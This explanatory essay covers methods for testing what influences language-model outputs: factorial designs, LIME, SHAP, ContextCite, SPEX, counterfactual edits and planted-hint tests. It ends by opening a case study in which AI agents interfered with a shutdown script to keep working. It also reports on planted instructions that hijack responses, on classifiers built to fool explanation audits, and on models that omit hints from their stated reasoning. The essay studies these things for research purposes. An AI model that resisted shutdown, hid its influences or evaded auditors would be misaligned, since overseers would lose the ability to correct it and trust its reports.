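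Philosophers call the either-cue case overdetermination. Suppose two stones hit a window at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. On the simplest counterfactual account of causation, something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. By that test, neither stone broke the window, which is hard to accept. One remedy, which fits Woodward's interventionism, is to remove one stone and see whether the other makes a difference, as geneticists do with backup genes.

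The both-cues case is more like a fire that needs both fuel and oxygen. The counterfactual test correctly identifies both as causes, but the fire can't be divided into a share due to fuel and a share due to oxygen. A method that gives each cue an attribution score therefore has to use some rule of its own to divide the credit.

It helps to ask separately whether a cue is necessary (deleting it from the full prompt stops the behavior) and whether it is sufficient (adding it alone produces the behavior). Each cue is sufficient but not necessary in the either-cue model, and necessary but not sufficient in the both-cues model. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applied both criteria to eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, comparing the factors each model cited as most important with their measured influence. How well the order of the cited factors matched their measured influence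 depended partly on the criterion used.

### Testing every combination

A full factorial design tests every combination of the factors. For two cues, A and B, that means four prompts. Write r₁₀ for the behavior rate with A present and B absent, and so on. The main effect of A is its average effect with and without B:

main effect of A = [(r₁₀ − r₀₀) + (r₁₁ − r₀₁)] / 2

The interaction is again the difference between two effects, here those of A with and without B:

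interaction = (r₁₁ − r₀₁) − (r₁₀ − r₀₀)

In both invented models, each cue has a main effect of 50 points, so the main effects can't distinguish them. The interaction is −100 points in the either-cue model, where adding a second cue has no further effect, and +100 points in the both-cues model, where neither cue has an effect without the other.

*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) used a full factorial design to test how models respond to manipulative users. It combined four styles, such as insulting the model or making approval conditional, with two system prompts, giving 32 versions of each question. Its primary measures are average effects, which are useful for ranking the styles but can't show whether two styles are substitutes or work only together. Calculating the interactions from the same data can show this.

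With three cues there are eight prompts. The main effect of A is the average rate in the four prompts that contain A minus the average in the other four. To get the interaction between A and B, we calculate it once with C present and once with C absent, and take the average. The three-way interaction is the difference between those two results:

three-way interaction = (r₁₁₁ − r₀₁₁ − r₁₀₁ + r₀₀₁) − (r₁₁₀ − r₀₁₀ − r₁₀₀ + r₀₀₀)

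Suppose the third cue is a note that someone else will check the figures later, and a model approves whenever at least two of the three cues are present. Approval doesn't change if we delete any one cue from the full prompt or add any one cue to a prompt with none. One-at-a-time experiments from either starting point would therefore find no effect, although approval is 0% with no cues and 100% with all three. The factorial design gives each cue a main effect of 50 points. Each two-way interaction averages zero, because it is +100 points without the remaining cue and −100 with it, and the three-way interaction is −200.

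A factorial design also uses responses efficiently, because every response helps estimate every main effect. *Optimizing cognitive-behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorder*, the plan for a trial with four treatment components and 16 conditions, warns against treating the trial as a comparison of 16 small groups. The trial estimates each component's effect by comparing the half of the participants who receive it with the half who don't.

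The table shows how many responses this saves if we want about 200 on each side of every main comparison. The one-at-a-time design needs 200 responses to the starting prompt and 200 to each altered prompt.

| Factors | One at a time: prompts | One at a time: responses | Full factorial: prompts | Full factorial: responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 600 | 4 | 400 |
| 3 | 4 | 800 | 8 | 400 |
| 5 | 6 | 1,200 | 32 | 416 |
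| 10 | 11 | 2,200 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

A program can assemble all 1,024 prompts from ten edits, but somebody should check that each combination makes sense. Each new two-setting factor doubles the number of combinations. Factors with three settings increase it faster, and five of them already produce 243 combinations.

Detecting an interaction also takes more data than detecting a main effect of the same size. In a design with two factors, a main effect is the difference between two halves of the responses, while an interaction is the difference between two differences, each calculated from two quarters of the responses. This doubles the standard error, so if detecting a main effect of 10 points takes 400 responses, detecting an interaction of 10 points takes about 1,600. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* therefore advises medical researchers to choose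 between testing several treatments efficiently and testing whether they interact. Researchers testing prompts can often collect the larger number of responses, though this is harder when each response is a long run by an agent.

A large design also produces many effects to test. Five factors have 5 main effects, 10 two-way interactions and 16 interactions among three or more factors. Even if none of these 31 effects were real, we would expect one or two to pass the 5% threshold, so Holm's correction is needed here too.

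### Testing only some of the combinations

A fractional factorial design runs a carefully chosen part of the full set. For three cues, half the set could be the three prompts with a single cue and the one with all three. Each cue is then present in two prompts and absent from two, so we can estimate its effect:

estimated effect of A = (r₁₀₀ + r₁₁₁) / 2 − (r₀₁₀ + r₀₀₁) / 2

This number equals the main effect of A plus half the interaction between B and C. The two are aliased, meaning that this design can't separate them however many responses we collect.

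This design cannot distinguish the model that needs two of the three cues from one that needs all three. Both approve 0% of the time in each single-cue prompt and 100% of the time with all three cues. The design therefore estimates an effect of 50 points for each cue in both cases, although the correct figure for the model that needs all three is 25. Running one prompt with two cues would distinguish the models.

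Larger fractional designs can separate main effects and two-way interactions from one another. With five factors, testing a well-chosen 16 of the 32 possible prompts aliases each main effect only with a four-way interaction, and each two-way interaction only with a three-way one. This works well if the three-way and four-way interactions are small. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST)*, the plan for an HIV trial, used a fractional design to test five components with 512 participants, whereas five separate experiments would have needed 2,560.

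It's harder to know whether complicated interactions are small in language models. *Green Shielding* (2026), which varied the content, format and tone of prompts, leaves open whether interactions produced some of the effects it found. If a model misbehaves only when four or five cues occur together, the complicated interactions will be large, and a fractional design will mix some of their effect into its estimates for single cues.

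Too many instructions in one prompt can confuse the model. For such cases, *TCARD* (2026) provides designs that include only a few of the possible instructions in each prompt while keeping the comparisons nearly balanced.

With ten possible cues, a sensible plan is to use a fractional design to find the few that seem to matter, then test those in every combination on new scenarios. A useful check before discarding the other cues is to delete them all together from the full prompt. If the behavior rate changes, at least one of them matters, even if none showed an effect in the first round.

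## Scoring which parts of an input mattered

A screening design requires someone to list the possible cues, which is practical for ten cues but not for a prompt with three pages of documents in which any sentence might have mattered. The automated version treats every word or sentence as a factor. A program deletes random sets of them, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula gives each part an attribution score, which measures how much that part contributed to the output.

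### Random deletions and a linear fit

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME, four years before Ribeiro's team published CheckList. One of their examples is a classifier that decides whether a newsgroup message is about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME looks for the reasons behind its verdict on a single message:

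1. Write each edited version of the message as a list z of ones and zeros, with 1 for a word that stays and 0 for a word that goes.
2. Draw a random number and keep that many words, chosen at random. Repeat this many times, for example 5,000.
3. Send each version to the classifier and record f(z), the probability it gives to the label in question.
4. Give each version a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original message and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
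5. Find the scores w that make the following sum as small as possible, allowing only a few words to have a score other than zero:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M)]²

The words that counted toward the classifier's prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a shortcut, and LIME revealed it without anyone having to suspect it first.

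The formula is a weighted sum, so it can't represent how one word's effect depends on another word. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is far from linear even near the original input. They recommend checking how well the formula fits the sampled versions. The scores also come from a random sample, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the resulting uncertainty.

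### Sharing out the credit

LIME's weights are a matter of judgment. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) instead starts from three requirements. The scores plus the model's output for an empty input should add up to its actual output. A part absent from the input should score zero. If a model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other parts are present, that part's score should not fall.

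They proved that only one set of additive scores meets all three requirements. These are the Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. Start with an empty input, add the parts one at a time in some order, and credit each part with the change in output when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For part i of M parts, this is

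φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and f(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

An exact calculation needs the output for every combination of parts, which means more than a million versions for 20 parts. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, fits a linear formula to a sample of versions, as LIME does, but gives a version that keeps k parts the weight

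(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

If the input has ten parts, a version that keeps one or nine of them gets 70 times the weight of a version that keeps five. With these weights, the fitted scores are the Shapley values.

### Equal scores for opposite models

The two invented budget reviewers from the previous section show what these scores leave out. One approves the budget if the prompt contains either cue, the colleagues' support or the deadline, and the other approves only if it contains both. There are two orders in which to add the cues, so the support gets half its credit from joining an empty prompt and half from joining a prompt that already has the deadline:

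Either-cue model: φ(support) = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

Both-cues model: φ(support) = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½

The deadline also scores one half in both models. But deleting the support from the full prompt leaves approval at 100% in the either-cue model and cuts it to zero in the both-cues model. So we can't predict from the scores what removing one cue will do. More data wouldn't help, because these scores are already exact.

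LIME-style scores can have the same problem, depending on how much of the input the experimenter usually deletes. Suppose each version keeps each cue with probability p, and we fit a linear formula without extra weights. Each cue then scores 1 − p in the either-cue model and p in the both-cues model. If p is 0.5, the two models again get equal scores. If p is 0.9, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, close to the true effects of deleting one cue (0 and 1). Readers therefore need to know how much of the input was usually deleted to interpret such scores.

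Testing each cue alone would distinguish the two cases. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) does this for models that take both images and text, comparing a model's answers to the image alone and the text alone with its answer to both together.

### Tracing a response to its context

LIME and Kernel SHAP need a single number as the output, such as the probability of a label, but a language model writes text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how likely the model is to write its original response again after some of the context is removed. The goal was to find which sentences in a set of documents led the model to make a particular statement. These may not be the sentences that support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence is the cause even if nothing in the documents supports what the model wrote.

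ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences from the context, with each set equally likely. For each resulting version, it computes the probability p of the original response and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, so it suits a linear formula better. It then fits the formula with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most scores to exactly zero. This works with few versions because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

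To check the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made fresh random deletions. They predicted the effect of each by adding up the scores of the remaining sentences, then compared the predicted ranking with the actual one. They tested two small open models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 deletions used to compute its scores, ContextCite generally matched or beat the alternatives, which included attention weights and deleting each sentence in turn. The researchers also planted instructions in the documents to hijack the response, and the planted text got the highest score more than 95% of the time.

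The method needs the probability of a fixed piece of text, which many commercial services don't provide. A tester could instead measure how often a behavior occurs, but 32 deletions with 30 replies each would take 960 replies, and any rate near 50% would still have a standard error of about 9 points.

Another option is to compute the scores on an open model and assume they apply to the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested this idea by deleting sentences from yes-or-no reading questions and comparing the effects across pairs of models. In every pair, the models' answers matched more closely than the effects of the deletions did, so two models can evidently reach the same answer from different sentences. The median agreement score for the effects was 0.45, and the highest was 0.83, for two versions of Llama.

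*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead trains a separate model to produce the scores. One of its tests checks whether the user's direct question ranks above background sentences. A method could pass that test without predicting how the black-box model responds when a sentence is removed.

### Finding parts that work together

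In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" are positive only as a pair. Methods that score words singly give each of them a positive score, which is misleading. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, therefore give scores to sets of words as well. They write the model's output as

f(m) = Σ (−1)^(number of masked parts in k) × F(k)

where m is the list of masked parts, the sum covers every set k of parts, and F(k) measures the influence of that set. In both of the invented budget reviewers, F is ¼ for each cue alone. For the pair of cues, it is −¼ in the either-cue model and +¼ in the both-cues model, so this description distinguishes the two models that Shapley values confuse.

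A hundred words can form about 10³⁰ different sets, far too many to test. SPEX assumes that only a few of these sets matter and borrows a technique from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message despite noise. It chooses which words to mask in each test so that the pattern of changes in the output identifies the words in an influential set.

Kang and colleagues tested the predictions on 10,000 fresh random masks per input. They measured accuracy with

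R² = 1 − Σ(predicted − actual)² / Σ(actual − average)²

A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that. The methods in each row below had the same number of queries.

| Input | Queries | SPEX | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 16,128–21,504 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 35,328–39,168 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
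| Questions on several articles, 8–15 sentences | 16,128–21,504 | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| Questions on several articles, 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SHAP does badly partly because Shapley values are meant to add up to the original output, not to predict the effect of deletions. SPEX beats LIME in every row, most clearly on short questions that require combining facts from different sentences. But when an input has up to 14 parts, testing every combination takes fewer queries than SPEX. On long inputs, SPEX needs tens of thousands of queries for a modest advantage over LIME, and these results come from small models that take little compute to run.

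The team also tried a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX traced much of the error to the combination of both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model was answering the famous version of the problem.

Llama 3.2 3B did about as badly, with 11.8% correct. For this model, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which says that pulling the lever might cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". This is surprising because the sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. But deleting the whole sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. The deletion is better evidence than the scores that prompted it because it directly measures the sentence's effect.

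In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of queries by using the fact that when a set of words has a large influence, the smaller sets inside it usually do too. They fit a series of small decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs, with each tree correcting the errors of the ones before, and then used the trees to identify the influential sets. For an input with n parts, they used between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) queries. With 100 parts, that is about 1,300 to 5,300 queries, compared with about 20,000 for SPEX.

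On 1,000 new masks per input, ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more accurate than linear scores on average. In tests on a small text classifier and a model that matches images to captions, it matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. It works less well when a set matters but its smaller parts don't. For example, if a model approves a budget when exactly one of two cues is present, neither cue has any effect on average, so their individual effects don't show that the pair matters.

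*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a few datasets. They also compared its results with human annotations that list the relevant text. Agreement with such a list can show that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that it found the right combinations.

### Inputs that no user would send

High accuracy on fresh masks doesn't show that the scores apply to ordinary inputs. A random mask hides about half the input on average, and SPEX replaces the hidden words with a placeholder. An R² of 0.76 therefore measures how well SPEX predicts a model's response to film reviews with about half their words missing. Deleting whole sentences, as ContextCite does, leaves more natural text, but the remaining sentences may refer to people or events introduced in the deleted ones.

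Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how badly this can mislead an auditor. They used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, and built a classifier that predicted whether a defendant was high-risk from race alone. Then they disguised it:

1. They made altered copies of real records in the way that LIME or SHAP would. For tables of numbers, LIME adds random noise to each value, and SHAP replaces some values with typical values from other records.
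2. They trained a second classifier to distinguish the altered records from the real ones.
3. They combined the two. If a record looked real, the system judged it by race. If it looked altered, the system judged it by a harmless decoy feature that had no connection with race.

LIME and SHAP learn almost entirely from altered records, so their explanations mostly reflected the harmless behavior. Before the disguise, race ranked as the most important feature. Afterward, the decoy ranked first for every defendant in the test set under LIME and for 84% under SHAP. On real test records, the disguised system still gave the same outputs as the openly racist one 100% of the time in the version built to fool LIME, and 91% of the time in the version built to fool SHAP.

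The attack depends on the second classifier recognizing altered records. When it did this poorly, race returned to the top of both rankings. An auditor could also expose the bias by changing only the defendant's race in a real record. The altered record would usually still look real, so the system would base its decision on race.

This problem can arise even when a language model's developer is honest, because the model may respond differently to damaged text than to ordinary text. If deletions cause it to output a request for the missing words, the scores will partly reflect which deletions make the text look damaged. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effects of a specified kind of edit, and the model's training must have prepared it for that kind of edit. For masking, the second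 condition means that training included masked text, which few outsiders can check for a commercial model.

### When the scores are no better than guessing

Even with natural inputs and a model that wasn't built to mislead, common attribution methods can't answer some questions. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 70% chance of approval, compared with an average of 50% for all applicants, and income is the only feature it uses. Shapley values must add up to the difference, so income scores +20 points. This score doesn't show whether a slightly higher income would help the applicant. It depends only on the 70% and the 50%, so it would be the same even if the chance of approval fell as income rose from that point.

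Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this result. Their theorem concerns how a model's output changes when one feature moves within a small range around its present value. It has five conditions:

- The method is *complete*, meaning that its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over a baseline, such as the training data.
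- The method is *linear*. If the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value. The proof also extends to features with separate values, provided there are more than a few of them.
- Some of the baseline lies outside the small range.
- The model could be any member of a rich enough family. The family must allow the behavior in question inside the range together with simple piecewise-linear behavior outside it, as ordinary neural networks do.

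Now take any test that uses only the scores to decide whether the output depends on the feature within the range. Its sensitivity is its chance of detecting a dependence that exists, and its specificity is its chance of correctly reporting that there is none. Both refer to the worst case over all the models in the family. The theorem states that

sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity

A test that uses the score to decide whether a model depends on a feature may do no better than random guessing. If the test correctly clears every model that ignores the feature at least 90% of the time, then it catches some models that depend on the feature at most about 10% of the time. The proof shows that a model with any given behavior near the input can have any score, because changing its behavior far from the input changes the score.

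The worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on eight real datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another complete and linear method, performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tables of data but was no better than guessing on images.

The theorem doesn't directly cover a sentence that is either present or absent, because such a feature has only two values. The two budget reviewers show a similar problem with such features, since their cues get identical scores, but deleting the cues has different effects. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and argues for scoring groups instead.

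### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues point out that the theorem limits what anyone can learn from the scores, but not what they can learn by querying the model. To find out whether the output changes when a feature moves by up to δ, one can try random values in that range and see whether any of them changes the output by more than ε. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, n queries give a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

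1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Suppose L is 1 and we want to detect a 1% change in output when the feature changes by up to 5%. Then 2ε / (Lδ) is 0.4, and five queries give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. The formula assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, so we would need several replies from a chatbot to each query.

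With text, we often want to know how the output changes when one particular sentence is deleted. Testing every sentence in a 98-sentence context this way takes 99 model calls, one for each deletion and one for the original. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few calls are enough to estimate all these effects at once, with a mathematical guarantee that depends on the model's behavior being stable. But even perfect estimates of single deletions would have the same limitations as any design that changes one thing at a time.

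Attribution scores are most useful for choosing what to test. If ContextCite picks out three sentences in a long prompt, the experimenter can test them in a full factorial design. Replacing each deleted sentence with a placebo sentence keeps every version of the prompt close to something a user might send.

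## Finding the smallest change that flips the output

The experiments so far start with an edit and measure its effect on the output. We can also start with a different output and search for the smallest edit that produces it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed using such edits to explain automated decisions to the people affected. A bank could tell an applicant that it refused a loan because they earn £30,000 a year, and that it would have agreed at £45,000, without revealing how its model works.

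### The nearest input with a different answer

Write x for the original input, f for the model and y′ for the output we want instead. Wachter and colleagues look for the input x′ that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the output is far from y′, and d measures how far x′ is from the original input. The search starts with a low λ and raises it until the output is close enough to y′.

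The distance d needs a common scale, because nobody can directly compare a year of age with a thousand pounds. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

The sum covers every feature k. MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a person's value for that feature and the median value. A change of a given size therefore counts for less if people vary a lot on that feature. Using this formula also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to read.

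Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example that we can solve by hand. A bank approves a loan if

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. Raising the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000 would be enough. Suppose the median absolute deviation is $25,000 for salaries and $5,000 for balances. Both changes then have a distance of 1, so they tie as the smallest change. If the deviation for balances were $10,000 instead, the higher balance would have a distance of 0.5 and would be the only smallest change, even though the bank's rule would be the same.

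A poor measure of distance can give absurd answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would give particular students an average prediction. When they measured distance as the plain sum of squared differences, the search raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the formula above, it left the grades unchanged and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

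### What one flip establishes

A counterfactual explanation that passes a check shows only that the model's output changes when these features have these values and the others stay the same. It doesn't establish a rule, so a model that approves a loan at a salary of $100,000 could still refuse one at $110,000.

Finding the smallest change that flips the output does not show that the unchanged features are irrelevant. In the law school example, the smallest changes for Black students included changing their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The smallest changes for white students involved only the exam score, so someone who saw only those would have had no sign that the network used race.

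The smallest change can still show differences that attribution scores miss. The two invented budget reviewers get identical Shapley values, but stopping approval requires deleting at least one cue for the both-cues model and at least two for the either-cue model.

A true counterfactual may also be poor advice. Changing the salary on the bank's form changes only that input to the model, but actually getting a raise can change other inputs too. Karimi and colleagues suppose that applicants save 30% of their salary. A raise to $85,000 would then add $3,000 to the balance, and the applicant would qualify for the loan without earning $100,000. The side effects can also hurt the applicant. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that someone who raises their income by changing jobs also resets their length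 of employment, and a lender may refuse them because of that.

Finally, the reported change may not be the smallest. Many search methods improve x′ in small steps and stop when no small step helps, even if a better answer lies elsewhere. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models to exploit this. An auditor comparing two groups would usually find that both needed similar-sized changes to get a good outcome. But after a small adjustment to the favored group's data, such as adding half a year to a man's age, the same search found changes for that group that were about half the size on loan data and up to 20 times smaller on crime data. Starting the search from a randomly shifted point nearly removed the advantage in one test, although the model trained against that search was also less accurate.

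### Small edits to text

Distance is harder to define for text. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) measures it as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. By this measure, deleting "not" is a small edit even though it reverses the meaning, while replacing every word with a synonym is a large one. The edited text should also read naturally, or the output may change only because the text looks damaged.

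Their method uses the model's gradients, which requires access to its internals. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, describe a method that can work without them:

1. Give a language model the text, its present label and the label we want, and ask for a small edit.
2. Send the edited text to the model under study. If it gives the label we want, stop.
3. Otherwise, give the language model feedback on the failed edit and ask it to try again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

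The feedback can be a probability, attribution scores, or the language model's written criticism of its own edit. With written criticism, the search needs only labels from the model under study.

In one test, BERT sorted news articles by topic, and Llama 3.3 70B edited the articles to change BERT's label. A single request for a minimal edit changed the label 41.6% of the time, and repeated attempts with written criticism raised this to 90.0%. But average similarity to the original articles fell from 0.71 to 0.53 out of 1, so some of the improvement probably came from making bigger edits. Since the search stops at the first edit that works, it's worth undoing the changes one at a time afterward to see which ones are necessary to flip the label.

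A chatbot's reply has no label to flip, so *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) lets the user choose a score, such as how far a new reply contradicts the original, and searches for a prompt edit that changes that score within a fixed number of queries.

Random variation causes more trouble here than in an ordinary experiment, because the search continues until an edit seems to flip the output. Suppose a model approves a budget 60% of the time whatever the prompt, and we start from a reply that approves it. If we try five edits that have no effect and read one reply to each, we will see at least one refusal 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). Any edit found this way needs a fresh set of replies to both the original and edited prompts before we conclude that it changes the output.

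### Asking the model for the edit

Asking the model what would have changed its answer would be much quicker. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, on three simple prediction tasks. In one, the model read a person's age and education and predicted whether they earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers collected each model's prediction for all of them. They therefore knew the smallest change that would flip any given answer.

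They then asked each model to revise the input so that it would have given the opposite answer, and tested the revision in a new conversation. The revisions nearly always worked, but they were far larger than necessary. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% were as small as possible. When o3 had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of its revisions described the largest house allowed, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

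When asked for the smallest change, the models changed too little instead of too much. On the income task, the share of revisions that flipped the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the share that matched a smallest change rose to only 15%.

Unstable predictions don't explain this, because 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed revisions on the income task failed under all 50 wordings the researchers tried. Difficulty with arithmetic doesn't explain it either, because o3 was always right when it had to pick the closest of four houses. The researchers also read 30 samples of written reasoning from one DeepSeek model, and in none of them did the model try to predict its own answer. It reasoned as if some other model would make the prediction. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

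More recent results on text look better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to reverse their own verdicts with minimal edits. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. But replacing "dull" with "engaging" can be enough to reverse a verdict on a film review, and nobody can list every possible review to find the smallest edit. A model could therefore succeed often on this task while making larger edits than necessary.

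### When explanations do help

A few months later, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about ordinary explanations. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model answered questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a question about a similar case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The test used 7,000 such pairs of questions.

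The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the errors.

Much of this gain doesn't require self-knowledge. It was nearly as large when the researchers swapped in an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 31.7% with another model's explanations and 35.9% with their own. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points.

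Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second question wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

The two sets of results are mostly compatible because the tasks are different. To find the smallest change, a model has to identify exactly where its answer flips. To help someone predict its answer to a similar case, it may only need to name the features that mattered and the direction of their influence. A model could correctly report that high blood pressure led it to predict heart disease without being able to identify whether its answer would change at 128 or at 118. The second study also used newer models, and both tests would have to be run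 on the same models to show how much that contributed to the difference in results.

A model's explanation is a reasonable source of ideas about which features to edit, but not of exact thresholds. If the explanation includes a specific change, one can test whether it flips the output by sending the edited input in a new conversation.

### Planting a reason

Testing an explanation is easier when the experimenter already knows something that influenced the answer. In a planted-cue test, the experimenter adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model mentions it when explaining its answer. Turpin and colleagues used hidden cues in this way in 2023 to test models' step-by-step reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a simple version:

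1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random and ask again, adding a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

The hint is an intervention on the input. The experimenter adds it and picks the hinted option at random, so which option it hints at doesn't depend on the question. If a model chooses the hinted option more often with the hint than without it, the hint caused the increase, whatever reasons the model gives. An explanation that cites only the facts of the question therefore omits a factor that affected the model's answers.

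Some switches to the hinted option would have happened without the hint. Suppose a model picks that option in 5% of repeat attempts without a hint and in 25% with one. Then chance may explain about a fifth of the answers that seem to follow the hint, and the model isn't at fault for not mentioning the hint in those cases.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. These mentions often appear only in the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open reasoning models followed a misleading hint. The final answer didn't acknowledge the hint in more than half of the cases, and in 11.8% the reasoning didn't either. In *Lie to Me* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in its reasoning 93% of the time but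 never in its answers. Those two figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search.

A model can mention the professor's hint and still work out the answer independently. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore also changes the hint's value in either the prompt or the model's written reasoning and compares the effects on the answer. If only the change in the prompt affects the answer, the hint is influencing it by a route that the written reasoning doesn't capture. Users can run only the prompt half of this test on services that don't let them edit a model's reasoning.

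Planted cues are also becoming less informative, because a model that ignores the hint gives experimenters nothing to examine. Mayne and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem". Karvonen and colleagues note that these tests also usually plant one known cue and measure one behavior chosen in advance, so a model that admits to following a professor may still leave out other influences. Experimenters can avoid both problems by using cues that already affect the model. Once an experiment has shown that a detail in an ordinary prompt changes the output, they can check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Swapping the men and women in GPT-5.2's dilemma did this without a planted hint.

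## A worked case: why models resisted being shut down

The experiments so far have mostly looked at what a model writes, but the same kinds of edit also work on agents, which are models that act by running commands or using other tools. In 2025, two groups of researchers used such edits to investigate why some agents had stopped a computer from shutting down. The groups largely agree about what the models did, but not about why.

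### Easy problems and a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, gave models control of a simulated computer and asked them to solve simple math problems. The model had to run a command to request each problem. Partway through, it saw a notice that requesting the next problem would shut the computer down. It could make the request and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown script and keep working.

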